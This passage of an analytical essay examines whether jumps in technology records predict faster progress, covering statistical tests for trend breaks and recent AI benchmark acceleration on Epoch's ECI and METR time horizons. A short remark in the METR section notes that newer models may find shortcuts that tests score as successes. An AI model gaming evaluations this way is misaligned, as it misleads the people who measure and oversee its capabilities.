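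## Possible causes and the tests that separate them

When a fast-improving technology takes over a record, that change causes both the jump and the faster progress, and neither causes the other. The two might also occur together for at least four other reasons. The table lists what each of the five explanations implies.

| Explanation | When faster progress begins | How long it lasts | If the jump had not happened |
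|---|---|---|---|
| New method with more room to improve | When researchers start using the method, possibly before the jump | Until the easy improvements run out | Progress speeds up anyway |
| Faster technology overtakes a slower one | In the new technology, years before the jump; in the record, at the jump | As long as the new technology keeps its pace | The record bends upwards without a jump |
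| Surge of money and effort | When the money arrives, usually before the jump | Until the money stops | Progress speeds up anyway |
| The jump attracts investment or speeds up research | After the jump, with a delay for hiring and building | As long as the extra money or better tools last | The old rate continues |
| Measurement alone | Between two readings | As long as the new rate lasts | There was no jump to remove |

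A jump causes faster progress afterwards only if it attracts investment or speeds up research. If a new method, a takeover or a surge of money causes both the jump and the faster progress, the jump can still help predict that progress, because a forecaster may see the jump before finding out what caused it.

### How each explanation works

Superconductor research is a good example of a new method leading to a jump. The theory that physicists published in 1957 seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers who had given up on the usual alloys found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. AI Impacts counts that discovery as only 26 years ahead of the trend, and Grace did not judge it robust. The 140-year jump came a year later, from the same family of materials. If nobody had found that particular material, physicists searching the family would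 probably have found other good ones.

A new method can also improve faster because its design is easier to improve. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, 2009) models how the connections between a technology's components affect its progress. When some components have more connections than others, a few can become bottlenecks that limit the technology's overall progress. A design without those bottlenecks could improve faster even if its first version was no better than the old technology.

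Overtaking is possible because each technology improves at its own roughly constant rate, a pattern for which *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a long line of studies. Overtaking alone produces a bend. To produce a jump, something must keep the new technology out of the record after it has become the better one. If the new technology gains n units a year, the old one gains o, and the new one stays out for w years after drawing level, then:

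jump = w(n − o) units, or w(n/o − 1) years of old progress

This is the formula for a bend that falls between two readings, with w as the gap. The jump is fast progress that had already happened but did not yet count.

Aircraft, which at first lacked the range to cross the Atlantic, fit this well. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. The first nonstop crossing, in 1919, averaged about 122 miles per hour. Aircraft had therefore gained almost 6 miles per hour a year for 16 years, while liners had been gaining about a quarter of a mile per hour a year. The formula gives a jump of roughly 350 years, and AI Impacts measured 351. (The comparison is rough, because 30 miles per hour was a top speed and the other figures are averages.)

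For missiles, physics set the minimum size of the jump. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight needs a certain speed to cover a given distance. If it launches at 45 degrees, its average speed over the ground is √(gR/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the range. For the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic, this gives about 6,900 knots, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth. The fastest military aircraft in AI Impacts' data had crossed at 288 knots, so any ballistic missile able to cross the ocean would have beaten the record more than twentyfold. Grace points out that someone who followed rocket speeds separately could have predicted this.

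When a jump happens because a new technology overtakes an old one, the size of the jump alone doesn't show how fast the new technology improves. A jump equal to 350 years of progress at the old rate could come from a technology that improves 23 times as fast as the old one and wasn't used until 16 years after it could have overtaken it. It could also come from one that improves 8 times as fast and wasn't used for 50 years after that point.

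A surge in spending may have caused the jump in explosive power that came with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. If money drives both the jump and the faster progress, progress should slow when the money stops. Progress should also speed up on related measures that the same money supports, even if they never jump.

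A jump can cause faster progress by showing investors that something is possible, or by giving researchers better tools. The 1986 superconductor set off a rush of discoveries, but it is hard to separate the effect of the rush from the potential of the new family of materials. The transatlantic telegraph is a counterexample. People celebrated in the streets when the 1858 cable worked, but it failed after about a month, the public lost confidence, and its promoter, Cyrus Field, could not raise enough money for another attempt until 1864. The next cable broke at sea in 1865, before it carried any messages. Field formed a new company and had a working cable by the following summer. He raised new money faster after the 1865 failure than after the 1858 jump, though the American Civil War probably added to the earlier delay.

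### Estimating the jump and the rate change separately

A researcher should first write down what counts as a jump and how to date it, using only data available at the time. The date could be, for example, the first reading more than ten years ahead of a line through the previous ten readings. After fixing the date, the researcher can look at the later data and estimate the regression equation of Lopez Bernal and colleagues, with eₜ added for noise:

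Yₜ = a + b·t + c·Xₜ + d·(t − t₀)·Xₜ + eₜ

Here c is again the jump, and d is the change in the yearly rate. Grace's remark implies that d tends to be positive after a positive c.

The equation needs both terms because a jump can otherwise be mistaken for a faster rate. In the earlier example, a quantity that gains 1 unit a year makes a single jump of 45 units. Suppose a researcher knows the old trend but fits only a change in slope, starting a year before the first higher reading. From the first five yearly readings after the jump, the researcher would estimate that the rate had risen to about 13 units a year.

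Standard software can produce the opposite error. Estima, a statistical software company, warns that Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's popular method for finding breaks can't handle a trend whose rate changes without a change in level. A researcher should therefore compare three versions of the equation: one with only a jump, one with only a bend, and one with both.

Adding readings improves the estimate of the change in rate, d, more than the estimate of the jump, c. With five readings on each side and independent noise, the standard error is 0.45 times the typical noise in one reading for d and 1.3 times for c. With ten on each side, it falls to 0.16 times for d and 0.9 times for c. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* gives two readings on each side as the minimum for estimating a change in slope. With exactly two, each line passes through both of its points, so the noise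 can't be estimated from the data.

The choice of statistical method can also change the result. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed 190 public health datasets using six ways of estimating this equation. Pairs of methods disagreed about statistical significance in 4 to 25 percent of datasets, depending on the pair. The differences came largely from how each method handles autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring readings to deviate from the trend in the same direction. Turner and colleagues recommend choosing the method in advance. Their typical dataset had 41 readings, more than many technology trends have.

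Autocorrelation is a serious problem in data on technology costs, which Farmer and Lafond found to behave like random walks. Suppose a cost follows a random walk with constant drift, and a researcher fits the equation to ten readings on each side of a date chosen beforehand, treating the noise in each reading as independent. Using the usual 5 percent test, the researcher will find a change in the rate more than half the time.

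It is safer to analyse the yearly changes:

Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁ = b + c·Pₜ + d·Aₜ + vₜ

Here Pₜ is 1 only in the year of the jump, Aₜ is 1 only in later years, and vₜ is the shock in year t. In this form, a jump is a single unusual yearly change, and a rate change is a shift in the average of all later yearly changes. A random walk no longer creates false rate changes, because its yearly shocks are independent.

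### Searching for the date of a rate change

To find out whether rate changes coincide with jumps, a researcher has to date the rate changes without using the jumps. The usual method is to try every possible date and choose the one where a break most improves the fit. Trying many dates makes a false discovery more likely, so the evidence for a break has to pass a higher threshold than it would for a single date chosen in advance.

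*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives thresholds for detecting a shift in one coefficient, such as the average yearly change. At the 5 percent level, the test statistic must exceed 3.79 if the date of the shift is known, or 8.68 if the researcher has searched the middle 70 percent of the data for it. A value of 8.68 or more would arise by chance about once in 300 tests with a known date, but once in 20 after such a search.

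The search leaves out both ends of the data because a few readings are not enough to estimate a separate rate. The manual page for Stata's *estat sbsingle*, a command that runs this kind of test, repeats Andrews's advice to exclude 15 percent at each end when there is no better guide. With that exclusion, a test on 40 yearly changes can't find a rate change that began in the last six years, which is the kind a forecaster most wants to know about.

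Andrews's thresholds can also be wrong for technology data. In *Testing Parameter Stability*, O'Reilly and Whelan (2005) found that the thresholds work poorly when a series depends heavily on its own past values or when its noise varies in size. They recommend calculating thresholds for each dataset from simulated series with similar noise.

Bai and Perron's method allows for several breaks and looks for the division of the series into segments that gives the smallest total squared error. A series of 100 readings has 5,050 possible segments, so a computer can fit a line to each one once and then find the best combination. Casini and Perron (2018) report in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that some simpler procedures, which find one break at a time, are unreliable for breaks in a linear trend. They also report that the usual confidence intervals for a break date are too narrow when the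 break is small. A more accurate method gives wider intervals, which sometimes cover the entire series.

To test whether jumps and rate changes are linked, a researcher could give the jump year its own term in the equation for yearly changes, then search the other years for a shift in the average. The separate term keeps the jump from biasing the estimated date of the rate change toward the jump year. In a series with 40 yearly changes, the search covers 28 possible dates, so a randomly placed rate change would fall within two years of a given jump about 18 percent of the time. If the share across many technologies were much higher, that would be evidence of a link.

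A real change in rate can be too small to help a forecast. Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks*, show that forecasters should ignore small changes, because a rate estimated from a few recent readings may be further from the truth than the old rate. Suppose a technology follows a random walk whose old drift, or average rate, is well known, and whose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.10. An estimate of the new drift from four years of data has a standard error of 0.05. If the drift has changed by less than 0.05, the old rate will on average give the better forecast.

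### Simulating the survey

Running the survey on artificial data is the best way to find out how many of Grace's matches its method could create. A researcher would generate thousands of sets of 38 trends in which jumps and rate changes occur independently. Each trend would have the same number and spacing of readings as one of the real trends, with similar noise, and only new records would count.

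The researcher would then score the trends by the rules in AI Impacts' methodology, under which a point can count as a discontinuity only if at least two points come before it. The rules leave the choice between a linear and an exponential trend to human judgement, so people would have to make that choice for a sample of the artificial graphs without knowing how the computer made them. They would also mark sharp rate changes at a glance, as Grace did.

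If these artificial surveys often produced 14 matches out of 15, Grace's count would be no evidence of a link. If they typically produced 8 or 9 and almost never reached 14, the count would be strong evidence. The researcher could also generate trends with rate changes but no jumps, to see how many discontinuities the method falsely detects.

The simulation should include how people suggested cases, because selection can create or hide a link. Suppose that 20 of 100 technologies have a jump and 20 have a rate change, independently, so 4 have both. If people suggest only the 36 technologies that have at least one of the two, the sample will show a strong negative correlation between jumps and rate changes, because only 4 of the 20 technologies with a jump have a rate change, while all 16 without a jump do.

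### Comparisons with trends that did not jump

Simulations can reveal a flaw in the method, but finding out what jumps predict requires data from real technologies. For each jump, a researcher would find similar technologies that had not recently jumped, had a similar past rate of progress and were measured equally often. If jumps predict faster progress, progress should speed up more after them than it does in the comparison technologies over the same years. Comparing the same years removes the effect of anything that sped up both groups, such as an economic boom or cheaper computers.

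Military and passenger speeds across the Atlantic provide one pair of trends to compare. They followed the same course until August 1957, when a Soviet missile, the R-7, raised the military record by about 500 years' worth of progress. That record could hardly rise much afterwards, because a payload that moves much faster goes into orbit. The passenger record didn't jump that year, but passenger aircraft kept getting faster into the 1970s, so the trend without the jump had more progress ahead of it. A few dozen such pairs could be enough to establish a rule, though one is not.

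#### Money and production

To tell whether faster progress came from a surge of money or from the jump itself, a researcher can check whether spending rose before or after the jump. Spending on the atomic bomb rose before it. If spending in a field is steady before a jump and rises only afterwards, the jump may have attracted the money. The order isn't conclusive, because investors may have expected the jump and invested before it happened. Unexpected jumps, such as those from a surprising laboratory result, are more informative because nobody could have planned spending around them.

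A surge of money should also affect several measures of a field at about the same time. Casini and Perron explain that researchers can date a shared break much more precisely by analysing related series together than by analysing each one alone. If cost, quality and speed all began to improve faster a year before one of them jumped, something other than the jump probably started the change.

Production figures can help to identify a new method. McNerney's model concerns Wright's law, under which each doubling of total output lowers the cost by a fixed percentage. If a jump came from a method with more room to improve, we would expect that percentage to be larger afterwards. If the percentage stays the same and output grows faster, demand or investment is a better explanation. However, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites the economist William Nordhaus, who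 showed in 2014 that a basic statistical problem makes it hard to separate learning through production from technical change that comes from elsewhere.

### When one jump seems to lead to another

Differences between trends can make it look as if one jump leads to another. Suppose half of all trends have a 10 percent chance of a jump in each decade, and the other half never jump. A trend chosen at random has a 5 percent chance of jumping in the next decade. Once a trend has jumped, we know it belongs to the half that can, so its chance of jumping in the next decade is 10 percent, twice as high, even though the first jump had no effect on it.

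The AI Impacts survey probably has this problem, because product features jumped far more often than other kinds of trend. Such differences could explain how many trends jumped more than once. In a simple model, each trend has its own constant rate of jumping, drawn from a gamma distribution (a flexible curve for positive quantities), and jumps never affect each other. When matched to the survey's 88 discontinuities and its 18 trends with none, the model predicts that 14.1 trends will have two or more, and AI Impacts found 14.

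Differences between trends are enough to explain why 70 percent of the trends with one discontinuity had another. But a model in which all trends start out alike and each jump makes the next more likely can produce exactly the same counts. The dates of the jumps can help separate these explanations. A trend's jumps should cluster in time if jumps cause further jumps, and be scattered at random over its history if trends merely differ.

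Some clusters of discontinuities may have a common cause. The *Great Eastern*, itself a discontinuity, helped to produce another by laying the 1866 telegraph cable. Grace doubts that the ship's size was necessary, because other ships had laid the first cable, though the 1866 cable was about twice as heavy. She suggests that the time and place may have been unusually good for lone enthusiasts to carry out ambitious projects.

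Jumps may be linked to faster progress even if neither causes the other, because a field in upheaval may have more jumps and more changes in its rate of progress. Researchers should therefore compare each trend after its jump with the same trend at earlier times and with other trends.

### How little fifteen cases can show

Grace found 15 trends with a sharp rate change, and the survey has 15 events that produced a robust discontinuity. Suppose those 15 events were unrelated, and that progress normally speeds up after 20 percent of ordinary points in a trend. If jumps had no effect, we would expect faster progress after about 3 of the 15 events. We would need at least 7 to conclude, by the usual 5 percent standard, that progress speeds up more often after jumps than after ordinary points.

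Suppose jumps do double the chance, to 40 percent. The expected number is then 6, and the chance of seeing 7 or more is 39 percent. A study of 15 jumps would therefore miss a doubling about six times in ten. The overlap and selection in the real survey make it even less likely to detect one.

Researchers also have to estimate the ordinary chance from comparison points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 40 percent, they would need about 80 jumps and 80 comparison points. With four comparison points for each jump, they would need about 50 jumps and 200 comparison points. Fifteen cases, an average of three per explanation, are far too few to choose between five explanations.

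### The "jolting technologies" proposal

In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposes a way to detect rising acceleration directly. The first derivative of a capability measure is the speed of progress, the second is the acceleration, and the third, which Orban calls the jolt, is the rate at which acceleration changes. He treats a lasting positive jolt as a sign that progress is "superexponential".

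An ordinary exponential trend also has a positive third derivative. If C = e^(kt), the third derivative is k³e^(kt), which is positive when k > 0. A technology that doubles every two years would therefore meet the criterion even though its growth rate is constant.

Orban acknowledges that a positive jolt doesn't guarantee shorter doubling times, but he says it is necessary for them. This is also wrong, because 1 + t² has a third derivative of zero, yet its percentage growth rate rises continuously from time 0 to time 1.

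He also gives a version of the measure that doesn't depend on units:

J = (C × third derivative) ÷ (first derivative × second derivative)

This test is more useful with a cutoff of 1 instead of 0. J is exactly 1 for every exponential trend, one third for a cubic such as t³, and 3 for a simple hyperbola. But it is easier to take the logarithm of C and check whether its slope rises.

Third derivatives are also very sensitive to noise. Suppose a quantity grows by 10 percent between readings and each reading has an error of about 1 percent. The difference between neighbouring readings is 10 percent with a typical error of 1.4 percent, so the growth is obvious. The third difference, calculated from four readings, is 0.1 percent with a typical error of about 4.5 percent. Smoothing helps, but it needs many readings and can make a sudden jump look like a short period of acceleration.

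Orban tested his detector on artificial data. At low noise it found 95 percent of true jolts, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. At high noise it found 85 percent, with a false alarm rate of 15 percent. If 10 of 100 trends really had a jolt, the detector would raise about 22 alarms at high noise, and only 8 or 9 would be correct. He writes that tests on real data are still to come. He also simulated sudden jumps but gives no separate error rates for them, so it is unclear how often the detector would mistake a jump for acceleration. Until someone measures that, the detector can't help show whether jumps come before faster progress.

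### A feasible study

A good study would start with data that researchers collected for other reasons, such as the cost series of Farmer and Lafond or the product histories of Sood and colleagues. It would use one trend for each technology, measured at least once a year. The cases in the AI Impacts survey would form a separate group, because people chose them for their jumps.

Enough large jumps might be hard to find. Sempere estimates that 8 to 24 percent of technologies have had a big discontinuity, so researchers would need to examine roughly 200 to 600 technologies to find 50 that have had one. Including jumps of at least three years of progress would give more cases. With yearly readings, a change in the rate of progress alone could produce a three-year discontinuity only if the rate at least quadrupled, so most of these jumps should be real. The researchers would analyse discontinuities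 of ten years or more separately, in case large jumps behave differently.

The researchers would count progress as faster if its rate over the next five years, excluding the jump itself, was at least one and a half times the rate over the previous twenty. With a drift of −0.10 and a typical shock of 0.10, noise alone would produce this result at almost one in five ordinary points, so comparison points are essential. They would repeat the measurement for years six to ten to distinguish a burst from sustained acceleration. They would also keep trends that stopped improving in the study.

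One person would identify the jumps and choose four comparison points for each, without seeing any later data. Another would measure the rate of progress after each point without knowing which points were jumps. The team would record whether each jump came from a new technology, how that technology had progressed before it took the lead, and how spending changed in the five years before and after the jump. Before starting, they would publish these rules and test them on simulated trends in which jumps have no link to later progress.

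| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Progress speeds up after 40 percent of jumps and 20 percent of comparison points, in both five-year periods | Jumps predict sustained acceleration |
| The difference appears only in the first five years | Jumps predict a short burst |
| The difference appears only in trends with widely spaced readings | Measurement creates the link |
| The difference disappears when each technology has its own trend | Overtaking explains the link |
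| The difference disappears among trends with similar earlier rises in spending | Money explains both |
| The difference remains for jumps with accidental timing, and spending rises only afterwards | Jumps cause faster progress |
| Progress speeds up equally often after jumps and comparison points | Jumps are of little use as a predictor |

With 50 jumps and 200 comparison points, the estimated difference would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Finding no difference would therefore be evidence against a doubling from 20 to 40 percent, but a rise from 20 to 30 percent would still be possible. Halving the margin would require four times as many jumps.

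## The speed-up in AI benchmark scores since 2024

Most historical technologies have measurements years or decades apart, which makes it hard to tell a sudden jump from a change in the rate of progress. AI companies now release a new best model every couple of months, and researchers test most of them on the same benchmarks. The scores cover one technology over a few years, but they are frequent enough to estimate a jump and a rate change separately.

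### Two scales for AI progress

A single benchmark can't follow AI models for long, because they soon get nearly every question right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI assumes that scores on each benchmark follow an S-shaped logistic curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. Software estimates all these values together from the full table of results. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, models with capabilities of 130, 140 and 150 should score 12, 50 and 88 percent. Because some models took both easy and hard benchmarks, the software can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they took no benchmarks in common.

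The units are arbitrary because Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A rate of 10 points a year therefore means nothing by itself, but a rise from 10 to 20 points a year means that progress on this scale has doubled in speed.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the task and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. A model tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against task length, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent success rate.

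GPT-5's horizon on the first version of the test was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 1.5 to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From one bend to two lines

In December 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Its researchers used 149 models from the previous four years, 17 of which had set a record. They fitted two straight lines joined at a single date, and of the 5,000 dates they tried, 8 April 2024 fitted best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85. Resampling the data gave a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio. The same method gave a 40 percent speed-up in the growth of METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

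Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the researchers used AIC and BIC to compare them. These standard measures penalise a fit for each extra number it estimates. Two lines scored better on both, with odds of about 13.5 to 1 on AIC and 5.7 to 1 on BIC. When the researchers resampled the records, two lines scored better about 90 percent of the time on AIC and 80 percent on BIC. This is moderate evidence that the pace changed. It doesn't show that the change was abrupt, because the only alternative tested was a single straight line.

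The method also couldn't detect a jump, because the two lines had to meet. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed both restrictions by comparing eight curves on four measures. One was a straight line, and another was a line that could bend once. A third was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, so it could include a jump and a change of pace. The other five were smooth curves that kept getting steeper, including a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola.

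The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers chose the six-month test of each curve's forecasts in advance, and checked whether leaving out any single observation would change which curve won.

Releases have become much more frequent, which can look like faster progress. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the ECI leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the typical leader has held the lead for about seven weeks. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the data prepared in four ways. One way was to draw straight lines between successive records, so that extra releases alone would not raise the measured pace. The main conclusions stayed the same.

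Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, probably because reasoning models arrived above the earlier trend and then improved faster. A smooth curve can get steeper, but it can't include a sudden jump. Several smooth accelerating curves predicted almost as well on each measure, however, so Epoch AI did not claim to know the exact pace. Nobody could have used separate lines to predict the change in advance, because there were no reasoning models to draw a line for until the first ones appeared.

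On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because of the benchmark's unusual conditions, which allow a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, at such conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a bend in the trend. The result is a reason to doubt that AI sped up equally at everything, but only weak evidence that it didn't speed up at some things.

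The latest of Epoch AI's three analyses uses the ECI scores as they stood on 1 September 2026. Epoch AI fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that set records and another to the 10 non-reasoning models that set records among non-reasoning models. Scores rose by 14 points a year for the reasoning models and by 6 for the others.

### The size of the jump

On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the fitted line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6. The gap gives an estimated jump of 4.7 points. The other models were gaining 6.4 points a year, so the jump was equal to about nine months of progress at that rate.

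AI Impacts would have measured the jump from one record to the next. The previous record was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0 in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6 twelve weeks later. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by an average of 3 points a year. At that rate, o1-mini's 6.6-point gain would have taken 2.2 years, so the discontinuity is about two years.

Both figures are far below the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. At 6.4 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would be a jump of 64 points. The gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the record holder in Epoch AI's September data, is 36 points. The survey would have recorded no discontinuity in AI in 2024, even though the rate of progress more than doubled by Epoch AI's estimate. It would have counted the speed-up, like that of the land speed record, as a rate change without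 a matching jump.

The jump could also be a change in the rate of progress that went unnoticed for a few months. If we extend the line for reasoning models backwards, it meets the line for other models in early February 2024. If progress sped up then but didn't show in released models until September, the result would be the same 4.7-point jump. This may have happened if OpenAI spent several months developing the new kind of model before releasing one. Similarly, aircraft gained speed for years before they could cross the Atlantic.

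The faster rate has been steady. From o1-mini to GPT-5, the record rose by 14.8 points a year, and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 by 14.9. If AI progress had followed one of the smooth accelerating curves, the record should have risen faster in the second period. Two straight lines with a step between them still fit the public models' scores better than those curves do.

### How much depends on GPT-4

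The old rate is less certain than the new one because it depends heavily on GPT-4. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 held the top place on the ECI for about a year, far longer than any model since. It scored about 3 points above the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted to models of its kind. As with the *Great Eastern*, the record then went unbroken, which makes the early trend look slow.

If GPT-4 is left out, the line fitted to the other nine records set by models without reasoning, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 10.8 points a year. The table compares this with the other ways of choosing the earlier trend. All three rows use the reasoning models' 14.2 points a year as the later rate.

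| Earlier trend | Points per year | Slope ratio | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records before reasoning models, March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 2 years |
| All ten records without reasoning, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 9 months |
| The same without GPT-4, February 2024 to February 2025 | 10.8 | 1.3 | 5 to 6 months |

The evidence for the jump is stronger than the evidence that the rate doubled. The estimated jump is between 4.7 and 4.9 points whether or not the fitted line includes GPT-4. Two models released within days of each other in late February 2025 show a similar gap. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason, scored 141.8. Estimates of the ratio of the new rate to the old one range from 1.3 to nearly 5.

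Dropping GPT-4 is a choice made after looking at the data, and it removes the only data point from 2023. The later models without reasoning may also have benefited from the same new training methods as the reasoning models, which would make their trend line too steep to represent progress under the old methods. The true ratio is therefore probably above 1.3. But part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may be the end of a slow year that followed an earlier jump.

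Scores for older models suggest the same, though they are much less certain. In the longer series that Epoch AI used in December 2025, the best score rose from 109 for Google's GLaM in mid-December 2021 to 126 for GPT-4 fifteen months later. That is about 13 points a year, nearly as fast as the pace since 2024. But GLaM's score could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 116, so this is only a hint. METR similarly warned in its study of Anthropic that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

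### METR's doubling times

The time horizon has also grown faster in recent years, but the figures depend on which tasks METR includes. In January 2026 METR enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks, removed some faulty ones, and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It then recalculated how long the horizon takes to double.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
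|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for its earliest models. The long-run figure includes the recent fast growth, so the difference between earlier and recent progress is greater than the table shows.

METR cautions that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, the estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The doubling time between those two models fell from 188 to 148 days, although neither model had changed. METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and thinks the new ones probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

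Long tasks are the weakest part of the test. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. The test also cannot measure an upper limit for a model that can do nearly every task. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

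The trend has changed little in the latest figures. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data as of October 2026, gives a doubling time for the time horizon of 129 days since 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158 days. It puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, down from the 14.5 hours METR first reported, because METR later corrected a calculation error. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that this model was slightly above the trend at 50 percent success and on or slightly below it at 80 percent.

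These figures provide little evidence about the second half of 2026. METR lists no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. According to Metavert, reviewers also rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that the test had scored as successful on tasks longer than eight hours. If newer models are better at finding shortcuts that the test scores as successes, the trend overstates their progress.

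### The dispute over reasoning models

Something other than reasoning models, the obvious cause, seems to have started the speed-up. Epoch AI's first estimate puts the start of the speed-up at 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. The 90 percent interval, from March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before their release.

However, the method can explain the early date. Suppose that progress followed Epoch AI's two later lines, with a jump in September 2024. A method that forces the lines to meet has to start the steeper line early so that it climbs high enough by September. It would probably put the bend somewhere between early February, when the two lines cross, and September, a range that includes April. The same method's estimate for time horizons is October 2024, slightly after the first reasoning models.

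The April date is therefore weak evidence that reasoning models didn't cause the speed-up. The progress of other models is better evidence that reasoning models don't explain all of it. From Claude 3 Opus onwards, the scores of the nine models without reasoning rose by nearly 11 points a year, and four of those models came out before o1-mini. Their gains can't be the result of long chains of reasoning in the models themselves.

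The name "reasoning model" also covers several changes. Epoch AI points out that, within the same few months, companies began to use more computing power when models answer questions, rely more on reinforcement learning late in training, and produce models that write out their reasoning. A company could have used more reinforcement learning to improve a model that answers directly. The effects of these changes can't be separated using the record series, because the models that set records after September 2024 had all of them.

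To separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of computing power spent on answers, a researcher would need to compare models that differ in only one respect, such as the same model with and without extra time to reason, or versions from different stages of reinforcement learning. If most of the gain appears only when the model has time to reason, then computing power spent on answers is the main cause. The cause matters for forecasts because companies may reach the limits of each change at different times.

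#### A boost from a low base

Matheus Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, argues that the acceleration may be temporary because companies have been expanding methods that are expensive to scale but started from very low levels. Suppose a company spends 100 units of computing power on a model's basic training and 1 unit on reinforcement learning. Raising reinforcement learning to 10 units increases the total by only 9 percent, and raising it from 10 to 100 not quite doubles the total. The next tenfold increase would take the total from 200 to 1,100.

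If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning brings a similar gain in capability, the first two are cheap and the third is very expensive. Progress would be fast while reinforcement learning was a small part of the budget, then slow once it could grow no faster than the whole budget. The models would keep their gains, as the superconductors and jet aircraft did, but the rate of progress would fall back towards its old level.

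Popst also argues that AI's help with research can't have started the acceleration, because the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools began to help researchers. That seems right for 2024, so for at least the first year or so, the jump can't have caused faster progress by giving researchers better tools. It could still have done so by showing rival companies that the new method worked, since several released their own reasoning models within months.

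### Whether the boost has faded

Popst's argument implies that progress will slow, but not when. The ECI shows no slowdown up to June 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro set the last record of 2025, 155.1, on 11 December. If progress had then returned to 6.4 points a year, the record would have reached about 158 by 9 June 2026. At 14.2 points a year, it would have reached 162. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on that date.

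No public model in Epoch AI's data beat that score in the following twelve weeks, and by 1 September the fitted line was nearly 3 points above the record. This could be the start of a slowdown, but it isn't unusual enough to show one. OpenAI's o1 kept the lead for more than three months from December 2024, and the record then returned to the trend. The line reaches about 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 164 to 174 for the next record. A new record well below 164 at that point would be the first clear sign of slower progress.

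METR's study of Anthropic suggests a further speed-up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this speed-up. That doesn't refute Popst, because a company could shift computing power between kinds of training without increasing its total any faster. But it suggests that a new source of progress may take over before the old one runs out, in which case the overall rate would never return to its earlier level.

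The public record also provides a simple test of Grace's advice. A forecaster on 12 September 2024 would have seen o1-mini's score of 136.6. Over the eighteen months up to the previous summer, the record had risen by about 3 points a year, and at that rate it would have reached 142 by June 2026. A forecaster who took the jump as a sign of faster progress would have predicted 147 by doubling the rate, or 152 by tripling it. All three forecasts would have been too low, but the two that assumed faster progress would have been closer.

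The advice would therefore have helped here for at least 21 months, which is already longer than the jet cars' burst of records but much shorter than the period after the first high-temperature superconductor. This is only one case, though, and AI Impacts would not have counted the jump because it was too small.

### Whether both scales could be misleading

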